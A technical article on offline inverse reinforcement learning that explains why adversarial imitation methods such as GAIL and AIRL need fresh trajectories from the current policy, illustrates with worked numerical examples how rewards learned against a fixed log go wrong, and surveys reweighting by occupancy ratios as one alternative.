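# Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Why Adversarial Imitation Fails Without New Environment Data, and What Can Replace It

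## Learning from demonstrations with and without access to the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, usually demonstrations by an expert. The reward function scores every situation and action, and represents the goal of the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and searches for behaviour with a high total score. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with the aims of teaching machines skills by example and finding out which reward a natural system is optimising.

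Most IRL methods guess a reward, find the behaviour it favours, run that behaviour in the environment, compare the result with the expert's record, and revise the guess. Offline IRL methods cannot run anything in the environment. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which presents one such method, defines the offline problem as recovering a reward solely from a static dataset, with no online sampling. Offline methods are useful in settings such as hospital wards and public roads, where nobody wants a half-trained system to try things out to improve its reward estimate.

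### States, rewards and occupancy

The usual model of a decision problem that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution ρ0 over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a driver, the state might include the car's position and speed and the cars nearby, and an action might be a turn of the wheel. Some papers, including *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021), use a cost function instead of a reward function. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward.

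A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and πE is the expert's policy. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards under π, and Qπ(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, give the recursion that ties the two together:

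Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Vπ(s′)]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

A policy also has an occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

dπ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over all time steps from t = 0, with π choosing the actions. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values add up to 1, so dπ is a probability distribution. Not every distribution qualifies, because a policy can only be in a state that it started in or moved to. The flow equation expresses this:

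Σ_a dπ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) dπ(s′, a′)

The mass at a state equals (1 − γ) times the initial mass there, plus γ times the mass flowing in. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how researchers model travel, compares this rule to the conservation of traffic on a road network, where a car at a junction either began its trip there or came from a neighbouring junction.

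Occupancy matters because it fixes a policy's total score. The expected discounted reward of π is

J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ dπ(s, a) r(s, a)

and the policy enters this formula only through dπ. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same amount under every reward function, including the one the expert had in mind and never wrote down. An imitator that matches the expert's occupancy dE does as well as the expert even if nobody ever learns what the expert wanted. The catch is that dπ depends on the transition probabilities as well as on the policy, and it shifts every time the policy changes.

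A toy road with two states, road and ditch, illustrates how far a policy's distribution of states can shift from the expert's. Every trip starts on the road, and the expert never leaves it. A second policy matches the expert on 99% of road steps, but swerves into the ditch on the other 1% and never gets out. With γ = 0.99, the discounted fraction of time this policy spends on the road satisfies d(road) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × d(road), so d(road) ≈ 0.50. The policy therefore spends about half of its discounted time in the ditch.

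### Copying the expert directly

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. Given recorded pairs (s, a), it picks the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising the average of log π(a | s). It needs no reward function or access to the environment, and it works with any standard classifier or neural network. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a 1988 system that steered a van, learned from human driving in this way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe cloning as the dominant approach to imitation from a fixed dataset.

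A cloned policy's errors compound. All the training states come from the expert's trajectories, but the cloned policy picks its own actions when it runs, and one mistake can put it in a state that no demonstration contains, where further mistakes are likely. Pomerleau had already noticed that recordings of human drivers hardly ever show how to get back into the lane, because the drivers stay in it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The toy road shows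 where the square comes from. A swerve at step t spoils all the steps that remain, so with ε = 0.001 and T = 100 the policy loses about five steps on average, whereas it would lose only a tenth of a step if each swerve spoiled a single step. Some problems do reach quadratic growth, although Foster and colleagues later proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss achieves linear growth for deterministic experts when the same policy is used at every time step.

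### Why one might want a reward as well

Cloning yields a policy but no reward function, which is enough if the policy will be used only in the conditions of the recordings. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for learning the reward function too, using highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, distance from the kerb and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could demonstrate competent driving but did not believe they could write down how to weight these factors. They held that the reward function, more than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

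The main attraction of learning a reward is that it can transfer to new situations. If a traveller's records yield a reward that assigns values to travel time, tolls and road types, a planner can use it to find a route to a destination the traveller never visited, or around a road that has since closed. A model cloned to predict the next turn has no basis for choosing a route in either case. Tran and colleagues add a warning that applies well beyond transport: the reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference, and a flexible reward model can just as easily fit the effects of congestion, a missing bus service or a gap in the GPS trace.

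Demonstrations also don't determine a unique reward. Ng and Russell showed that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal; a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng therefore aimed to match the expert's value without identifying its reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, w · φ(s). A policy's value is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under π. If μ(π) lies within ε of the expert's totals, the policy's value lies within ε of the expert's for any weights w of length at most 1, so the guarantee holds even if the learned weights are wrong.

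Their algorithm is worth following step by step, because later methods inherit its shape:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
3. Compute the new policy's feature totals μ(π), or estimate them from sample runs.
4. Repeat until the margin falls to ε.

Steps 2 and 3 require either the transition probabilities or the ability to run the policy in the environment. Adversarial imitation has the same requirement. It replaces the weights with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the current policy's.

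### What "offline" rules out

Levine and colleagues distinguish three ways of collecting data for reinforcement learning. In on-policy learning, each update uses data that the current policy has just collected. In off-policy learning, the learner trains on a replay buffer of transitions from all earlier policies, and each new policy adds more by acting in the environment. In offline learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset collected by some behaviour policy, which may be unknown, and the learned policy is run in the environment only after training ends.

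Off-policy and offline learning are easy to confuse because both involve learning from another policy's data. But Levine and colleagues point out that many common off-policy methods fail without some new on-policy data. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids "batch", the older term for offline learning, because it can also refer to methods that gather new data between rounds.

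In imitation learning, the expert is another possible source of new information. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. This addresses the cause of compounding error, because the policy now trains on the states its own mistakes lead to. However, it needs an expert who is available and willing to answer. Tran and colleagues note that this is rarely possible with travel records, because a household that filled in a travel diary years ago cannot say which way it would have turned at a junction it never reached. In the strict sense, the offline setting excludes querying either the environment or the expert.

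Teaching software has limited access to new environment data in practice. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, studied a probability tutor that decides whether a student should solve each problem alone, study a worked example or work through it with the tutor. Standard deep reinforcement learning needs millions of interactions, but many earlier studies in education had fewer than 3,000 student trajectories, and testing bad policies on students raises ethical objections. Islam therefore trained a policy on the logged choices of 244 students from five semesters, and only then tested it in a classroom study with 104 undergraduates. The policy overrode a student's choice when it differed from its own. Students who used it scored higher on the final test than those whose tutor followed an expert-designed scheme without adaptive guidance. Islam also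 applied related offline methods to hospital records, where trial and error on patients is even harder to defend.

### Two different offline problems

"Offline IRL" refers to two different problems, and confusing them leads to many mistaken arguments in the field. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), for example, lists it as a single setting with no access to the dynamics, no given reward and one "behavior dataset", although the problem depends greatly on what that dataset contains.

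In the narrower problem, which Foster and colleagues analyse, the learner has only complete demonstration trajectories from the expert policy πE. The distribution of the logged data, dD, is then the expert's own distribution, dE, apart from sampling noise. The log therefore contains almost no information about what happens when the learner acts differently from the expert, including how to recover from a mistake.

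In the broader problem, the learner also has supplementary data, meaning logged transitions of mixed or unknown quality. Jarboui and Perchet work in this setting, with a few expert demonstrations and a larger exploratory log. The demonstrations show what is desirable, and the log shows how the environment responds to many actions that the expert would not take. For example, a bad driver's log still shows where the road bends. Plain cloning cannot use this information, because it either trains only on the demonstrations and ignores the log, or trains on everything and copies the bad actions along with the good. *TROFI* (2025), which learns a reward from ranked trajectories and needs no optimal demonstrations, similarly argues that a clone will never outperform the data it copies.

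Supplementary data can also make the learned policy worse. Islam found that adding imperfect student trajectories had this effect when they were not ranked by quality, while ranked trajectories improved the policy. A method for the broader problem has to separate the log's evidence about how the environment behaves from its evidence about how to act.

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions about what should replace the missing runs of the current policy:

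1. Reweight the logged data, so that averages over the log stand in for averages over the behaviour of the policy one wants to train or evaluate.
2. Learn a model of the environment from the log and generate the missing trajectories inside it.
3. Fit a reward in a way that never requires the current policy's distribution, for example from rankings of the logged trajectories.
4. Accept that with expert demonstrations alone no offline method can improve on cloning in the worst case, and clone the expert.

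## Why adversarial imitation needs the current policy's trajectories, and what fails on a fixed log

All four proposals address one term in the training objective, the average over the state-action pairs that the current policy visits. This term already appears in maximum-entropy IRL, from which adversarial imitation developed.

### The maximum-entropy gradient

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, treats the expert as noisy. The best trajectories are the most likely, and a trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its total reward drops. In an environment with a fixed starting state and deterministic transitions, each possible trajectory τ has the probability

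pθ(τ) = exp(Σ_t rθ(s_t, a_t)) / Z(θ)

Here rθ is a reward function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(Σ_t rθ) over every trajectory the environment allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Fitting the reward means choosing θ so that the demonstrations become as probable as possible. The log-probability of a demonstration is its total reward minus ln Z(θ). The total reward depends only on the demonstration, so its gradient is easy to compute. The gradient of ln Z(θ) is harder:

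∇ ln Z(θ) = Σ_τ pθ(τ) Σ_t ∇rθ(s_t, a_t)

This is an average over trajectories drawn from the model itself. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two parts into the gradient of the average log-probability L:

∇L(θ) = E_πE[Σ_t ∇rθ(s_t, a_t)] − E_π[Σ_t ∇rθ(s_t, a_t)]

The policy π in the last term produces trajectories with probability pθ. It maximizes the current reward plus a bonus for randomness. A variant of the model also covers random transitions, and its gradient has the same form.

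Each update therefore raises the reward for pairs that the expert visits more often than the policy, and lowers it for pairs that the policy visits more often. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the policy's, which is the gap that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm closes. Without the policy's average, the reward could rise without limit on the demonstrations, or everywhere at once.

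*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) discusses how to compute Z. Dynamic programming gives it exactly in small, discrete problems with known transitions. When the transitions are unknown, guided cost learning trains a separate sampling policy, runs it, and weights each sampled trajectory to correct for how often the policy produces it. The estimate becomes very noisy if the policy misses trajectories that score highly under the current reward, so the policy has to change along with the reward. Finn and colleagues proved that alternating between updating the reward and the policy is equivalent to training a form of generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data.

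### GAIL's two averages

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reached a similar algorithm by asking what policy results from running IRL and then running reinforcement learning on the cost it returns. The resulting policy has an occupancy close to the expert's, and the penalty on the cost function determines how to measure closeness. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents the method this way. With no penalty, the policy has to match the expert's recorded occupancy exactly. That is useless with finite data in a large environment, because most state-action pairs never occur in the demonstrations and the policy would have to avoid all of them.

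Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns the comparison into a classification problem. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains a discriminator D(s, a) between 0 and 1. If D stands for the probability that a pair came from the expert, the discriminator maximises

E_dE[ln D(s, a)] + E_dπ[ln(1 − D(s, a))]

and the policy tries to make the same quantity small, with an optional bonus for randomness. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, so that a high D marks the policy's own pairs and ln D is a cost.) The demonstrations supply samples for the average over dE. The average over dπ needs on-policy samples.

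The best discriminator for a given policy follows from a line of calculus. At each pair, D should maximise dE ln D + dπ ln(1 − D). Setting the derivative dE/D − dπ/(1 − D) to zero gives

D*(s, a) = dE(s, a) / (dE(s, a) + dπ(s, a))

and hence

ln D* − ln(1 − D*) = ln(dE(s, a) / dπ(s, a))

A classifier can thus estimate the ratio of two distributions without estimating either one. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, use the logarithm of this ratio as the reward. Its average under the policy is −KL(dπ‖dE), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q and is zero only when they match. Maximising the reward therefore moves the policy's occupancy towards the expert's. GAIL's original objective uses the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the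 average of the two.

The ratio has dπ in its denominator, so the reward for an action falls as the policy takes it more often. If the expert takes an action occasionally and the policy takes it more often than that, the ratio drops below 1 and the reward turns negative. When the policy matches the expert exactly, the reward is zero everywhere.

The formula for turning D into a reward can itself bias the policy. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the common choice −ln(1 − D) is always positive, so a policy can score well by looping near the expert's path without finishing the task. The alternative ln D is always negative, so it favours ending the episode early. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright, they ran −ln(1 − D) with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every pair. Without any demonstrations,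 the policy reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behaviour cloning. A good score for an imitator is therefore weak evidence that its discriminator learned anything about the expert. To correct this bias, they learned a reward for the state after an episode ends, where earlier implementations had assumed zero.

### One round of training

Each round of GAIL runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
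2. Update the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Score the recorded pairs with the new discriminator, and add up the discounted scores along each trajectory to estimate how good each action was.
4. Shift the policy slightly towards the actions with better estimates.

The next round starts with new trajectories because the policy has changed. For the policy step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The recorded trajectories serve as the discriminator's negative examples and show what follows from each action.

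Suppose a driving policy trained by imitation brakes too often at green lights. Its trajectories contain many such stops and the expert's contain almost none, so the discriminator learns to give them a low score. The next policy stops less often. If it starts to run amber lights, the next batch of trajectories will contain that mistake, and the discriminator will learn to penalise it too. The expert's recordings could not have supplied these examples because they contain neither mistake.

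### How AIRL differs

GAIL's discriminator is of little use as a reward once training ends, because at a perfect match it outputs 0.5 everywhere. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to leave a usable reward behind. They build the policy's known action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

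The policy's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), then simplifies to f − ln π(a | s), where the second term adds a bonus for unlikely actions. When D settles at 0.5, f equals ln πE(a | s), so it is still higher for actions the expert prefers. The function h can absorb the part of f that reflects where an action leads, leaving g as the candidate for the expert's reward. In many of their experiments, Fu and colleagues let g depend only on the state.

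They tested whether such a reward transfers by training on a simulated four-legged robot, then shrinking and disabling two of its legs. On the altered robot, a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, carried over unchanged, scored −59. AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well on imitation tasks where nothing changed between training and testing.

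Knowing π(a | s) does not free AIRL from running the policy. Before training converges, the best f that depends freely on state and action is

f(s, a) = ln πE(a | s) + ln(dE(s) / dπ(s))

where dE(s) and dπ(s) are the shares of time that the expert and the policy spend in state s. The action probabilities of π have cancelled out, but its state distribution remains, and that depends on the environment. The algorithm accordingly executes π in every round. AIRL remains in use in this form: *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) repeats the same cycle of generating trajectories, updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

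### The cost in interactions

Adversarial imitation can perform well with few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where simulated bodies learn to walk, run or hop. Each expert trajectory supplied about 50 state-action pairs. With four trajectories on Hopper, GAIL scored 3,614, slightly above the expert's 3,571, while behaviour cloning scored 51. With 25 trajectories, cloning reached 3,384. Cloning outperformed GAIL on one task, Reacher, in which a simulated arm has to touch a target.

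GAIL needs many environment steps to do this. Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 pairs in each of 500 rounds on most of the locomotion tasks, or 25 million in total, and 75 million on the humanoid. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, put the requirement at about 3 million steps for MuJoCo locomotion. The figures vary with the implementation; Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues reported that a different policy optimiser cut 25 million steps to about 10 million. Even 3 million steps is wholly impractical in the settings where people want offline methods. At ten decisions a second, it would take 83 hours of driving by a policy that does not yet work. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that GAIL needs many steps, and noted that it used about as many as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

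They expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up training considerably, but later work found that it hardly helps. Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, traced the problem to the discriminator. They pretrained policies with several offline imitation methods and then continued with GAIL. Performance dropped at the start in every case, because a freshly initialised discriminator gives random rewards and the policy loses what it had learned. The drop disappeared when they first ran each pretrained policy for more than 100 trajectories and trained the discriminator on those before updating the policy. Evidently, even with a good policy and good demonstrations, the discriminator also has to be trained on that particular policy's behaviour.

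### A fixed log contains no samples from the current policy

Step 1 of the loop is impossible offline. Jarboui and Perchet point out that both halves of adversarial IRL, the discriminator and the reinforcement learner, then lack input because they assume access to trajectories from π.

The policy itself is available, so for any state in the log one can compute which actions it would choose. It is tempting to take states from the log, draw actions from π, and use the resulting pairs as the negative examples. This corrects only half of the mismatch. *Dual-Force* (2025) states the relevant decomposition:

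KL(dπ(s, a)‖dD(s, a)) = KL(dπ(s)‖dD(s)) + E_dπ[KL(π(· | s)‖πD(· | s))]

where πD is the policy that produced the log. Redrawing the actions removes the last term, but the mismatch in states remains. In the toy road from the previous section, the imitator spends about half of its discounted time in the ditch. A log of expert driving contains no ditch states, so relabelling its actions yields some swerves and nothing of what comes after them. The log cannot even reveal that the ditch is inescapable.

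### Training the discriminator against the log changes the objective

The obvious substitute is to train the discriminator to distinguish the expert's pairs from the logged pairs. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) makes a similar substitution in the online setting by drawing the discriminator's negative examples from a replay buffer, so that old data remain useful. On average, DAC needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL, and within a million steps it outperformed GAIL on every task in the comparison. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) applied the same idea to AIRL.

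The buffer holds a mixture of data from all the policies so far, which is not the current policy's distribution. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues give the exact correction, which is to multiply each buffer sample by the policy's density divided by the buffer's. They left it out, because the densities are hard to estimate and the weights can make the updates very noisy, and reported that the algorithm works well without it. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson later objected that the uncorrected version no longer guarantees a match with the expert, especially when the buffer is far from the current policy. (Their own method, ValueDICE, rewrites the objective so that it needs no samples from dπ.)

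With a fixed log, the best discriminator gives the reward ln(dE/dD) where it should give ln(dE/dπ). Splitting the log-ratio shows what the change does:

ln(dE/dD) = ln(dE/dπ) + ln(dπ/dD)

Averaging both sides over the policy's own pairs gives

E_π[ln(dE/dD)] = −KL(dπ‖dE) + KL(dπ‖dD)

*Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023) includes a short proof, and *Dual-Force* proves the state-only version. The term −KL(dπ‖dE) is the original objective. The added term, KL(dπ‖dD), grows as the policy's behavior diverges from the log, so the substituted reward encourages the policy to move away from the data. An offline learner should instead stay close to the data, since its estimates are worst where it has none.

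The identity holds only where the log has data. At a pair that appears in neither the expert data nor the log, the ratio is 0/0, so the discriminator's output depends on how its network extrapolates.

A numerical example with two states, A and B, shows the effect. The action "stay" keeps the agent in its current state, "move" takes it to the other state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Every run starts in A. The expert stays with probability 0.95 in A and 0.1 in B, so it spends most of its time in A and makes occasional short trips to B. The policy that generated the log picks each action with probability 0.5.

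The flow equation gives the expert's share of time in A as d(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.95 d(A) + 0.9 d(B)). With d(B) = 1 − d(A), the solution is d(A) ≈ 0.953. The log's share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Multiplying by the action probabilities gives the occupancies:

| State and action | Expert dE | Log dD | Substituted reward ln(dE/dD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.905 | 0.275 | 1.19 |
| A, move | 0.048 | 0.275 | −1.75 |
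| B, stay | 0.005 | 0.225 | −3.87 |
| B, move | 0.042 | 0.225 | −1.67 |

Staying in A is the only pair with a positive reward, so the best policy under this reward stays in A forever. Three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | KL from the log | KL from the expert | Average substituted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in A | 1.29 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| The expert's policy | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
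| The log's policy | 0 | 1.40 | −1.40 |

In each row, the reward is the distance from the log minus the distance from the expert. The expert's policy is the optimum of the matching problem because its distance from the expert is zero, yet it gets a lower reward than a policy that never visits B. This difference is serious if B is where the expert recharges its battery.

The substituted reward initially points in a sensible direction. It equals GAIL's first-round reward if training starts from the policy that made the log. In GAIL, the reward for staying in A would shrink as the policy stayed more often, and reach zero at the expert's rate. With the fixed log, the reward remains at its initial value of 1.19, so the policy ends up staying in A more often than the expert does. A bonus for randomness would bring back some of the trips to B, but how many would depend on the size of the bonus.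 Ho and Ermon used no such bonus in most of their experiments.

DAC can correct the overshoot because it keeps adding new trajectories to its buffer. Suppose its policy started staying in A permanently, and those runs came to make up 95% of the buffer, with the uniform policy's data as the other 5%. "A, stay" would then make up about 0.964 of the buffer, more than the expert's 0.905. The reward for staying in A would fall to −0.06 and the reward for moving to B would rise to 1.24, which would push the policy back towards B.

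Used as a fixed log, the same mixture would do much more damage than the uniform log. The rewards learned from it are positive for both moves and negative for both stays, so the best policy moves at every step. That policy's average reward is 1.28, against 0.05 for the expert's policy, although the expert stays put about 91% of the time. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so what the policy learns depends on who produced the log. A log that closely resembles the expert can lead to worse imitation than one made by coin flips.

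When the log contains only the expert's demonstrations, dD equals dE, so the substituted reward is zero on every recorded pair. The discriminator is then trained on the same data for both classes, and any nonzero reward it produces comes from sampling noise or extrapolation.

None of this makes ln(dE/dD) worthless as a reward. Yue and colleagues rearrange the identity so that the unwanted term becomes an explicit penalty:

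−KL(dπ‖dE) = E_π[ln(dE/dD)] − KL(dπ‖dD)

In the two-state example, subtracting a penalty for distance from the log correctly ranks the expert (0) above the policy that always stays (−0.10). A discriminator trained once on logged data can supply the reward on the right-hand side, but the penalty still contains dπ, so computing it requires an estimate of the policy's occupancy. ORIL, an offline method that uses a fixed discriminator between expert and logged data as its reward, does not use this penalty.

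### Value errors on unseen actions

Suppose someone hands the learner a perfect reward function. The policy step can still fail on a fixed log. Most methods that reuse old data learn a value function Q by moving Q(s, a) towards a target:

r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The state s′ comes from the log, but the action π(s′) comes from the current policy and may not appear in the log. If it doesn't, the network's estimate of its value is a guess. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error and tests how much harm it does.

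They trained DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm, on Hopper with the true reward and no access to the environment, using three kinds of data:

- **A diverse log.** It contained all the transitions from a million steps of training, with a lot of noise in the actions for wider coverage.
- **Shared data.** A second DDPG agent learned from exactly the same buffer as the agent that was collecting the data, at the same time.
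- **Expert data.** A trained agent supplied a million transitions.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The shared-data result is the most striking, because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions and differed only in whose actions filled the buffer, yet the gap was large in every trial. With the expert data, the offline agent soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, because it had overestimated their value, and it failed to learn the task. An offline IRL learner with only demonstrations has the same kind of expert log, usually with far fewer than a million transitions.

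Random errors turn into systematic overestimates because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that even if each estimate is right on average, the expected maximum of the estimates is at least as large as the true maximum. For example, if ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. Errors are likely to be larger for actions with little data, so those actions are the most likely to have the highest estimate.

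The overestimate then spreads through the targets. Fujimoto and colleagues work out the error exactly for problems with finitely many states, where it is possible to compare the true transition probabilities P with the frequencies PD in the log. For a policy π, the error ε = Qπ − QD satisfies

ε(s, a) = Σ_{s′} [P(s′ | s, a) − PD(s′ | s, a)] (r(s, a, s′) + γ VD(s′)) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s′) ε(s′, a′)

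QD and VD are the values the log implies. The first sum is the new error at this pair, which comes from wrong or missing information about where the action leads. The second sum adds the errors from the pairs the policy visits next. If every step adds an error of the same size and sign, the total error is 1/(1 − γ) times the error from a single step, or 100 times at γ = 0.99.

An online learner gets some benefit from overestimates. It tries the overrated action, learns its actual value and lowers the estimate, so the error works as a kind of exploration. Fujimoto and colleagues write that in a fixed log the error "will never be corrected". Jarboui and Perchet describe the same process in terms of costs, where the policy favors actions whose cost it has underestimated.

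Reweighting the logged samples does not solve this, because a weight can make a rare sample count for more but cannot replace a missing one. Fujimoto and colleagues note that weighting the training loss by the current policy's probabilities can still give poor estimates when the policy's likely actions are missing from the log. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same point about absent state-action pairs.

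Adversarial imitation is more exposed to the problem than these experiments suggest, because its reward is also an estimate. If the discriminator and the value function both overrate an unseen action, online training corrects both errors, because the policy takes the action, the discriminator is trained on it as a negative example, and the value function is trained on its consequences. Offline, the policy can't try the action, so neither error is corrected and the two add up.

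Offline reinforcement learning has established remedies for the policy step. Some methods keep the policy close to the logged actions, and others lower the estimated value of anything outside the log. Jarboui and Perchet could use one of these methods in their offline IRL algorithm, but they found no equivalent for the discriminator step and had to build a way to estimate the current policy's distribution from the log.

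## How to estimate a policy's state-action distribution from logged data

Several methods estimate dπ by combining the policy's known action probabilities with the logged transitions, without running the policy or learning a model that generates future states.

Most methods for estimating a policy's state-action distribution dπ from logged data come from off-policy evaluation, the problem of estimating one policy's score from data that another policy collected. Off-policy evaluation estimates a single number for a fixed reward function. In adversarial imitation, the reward keeps changing, so the estimate of dπ must give the right average for each new reward. Estimating dπ is hard even when π is fixed.

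### Products of importance weights

Importance sampling, the classical method, keeps the logged trajectories whole and changes how much each one counts. Suppose the log came from a single known policy πD. A trajectory of T steps is then

ρ = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / πD(a_t | s_t)

times as likely under π as under πD. The transition probabilities cancel, because both policies face the same environment. Weighting each trajectory's total reward by ρ gives an estimate that is right on average. A refinement called per-decision importance sampling multiplies the reward at step t only by the weights up to step t, since later actions cannot affect it.

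The problem is variance, as the two-state example from the previous section shows. Every run starts in A, γ is 0.9, and the log comes from a policy that stays or moves with probability 0.5 each. Suppose the learner's current policy stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Each logged "stay" in A then gets the weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, each "move" from A gets 0.4, and every action in B gets 1.

The product of these weights averages 1 at any trajectory length. But the weights for one stay and one move in A multiply to 0.64, so a typical product shrinks as the trajectory gets longer. After 100 steps it is around 0.00001, and the average of 1 comes from very rare trajectories with enormous weights. The variance of the product is then about 2 trillion. Even if we discount the product by 0.9 per step, its variance grows by about 8% per step.

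*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this behaviour is general. If the logging policy πD keeps revisiting the whole state space, ρ shrinks towards zero at the rate e^(−cT), where c is the average KL divergence of π's action probabilities from πD's. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the variance of the whole-trajectory estimate grows at least exponentially with T. Per-decision weights avoid this exponential growth only if discounting or falling rewards offset it.

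### The occupancy ratio

Trajectory weights correct for the entire history, but an average over dπ depends only on how often the policy visits each pair. It is enough to weight single pairs by the occupancy ratio

w(s, a) = dπ(s, a) / dD(s, a)

For any function g, the average of w·g over the log equals the average of g over dπ.

In the example, the flow equation gives the learner's share of time in A as d(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.8 d(A) + 0.5 d(B)). With d(B) = 1 − d(A), the solution is d(A) ≈ 0.753. Multiplying by the action probabilities and dividing by the log's occupancies gives the ratios:

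| State and action | Log dD | Ratio w | Log reweighted by w | Log reweighted by π/πD only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.275 | 2.19 | 0.603 | 0.440 |
| A, move | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.151 | 0.110 |
| B, stay | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.123 | 0.225 |
| B, move | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.123 | 0.225 |

The fourth column equals dπ exactly. It puts 0.753 of the mass on state A, split 80 to 20 between staying and moving. The last column comes from relabelling logged states with the policy's own actions, which corrects the action probabilities but leaves the share of time in A at the log's 55%.

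A discriminator trained on the reweighted log would give this policy the reward GAIL is designed to give. The reward for staying in A would be ln(0.905/0.603) ≈ 0.41, compared with 1.19 from the unweighted log. No weight exceeds 2.19, regardless of run length.

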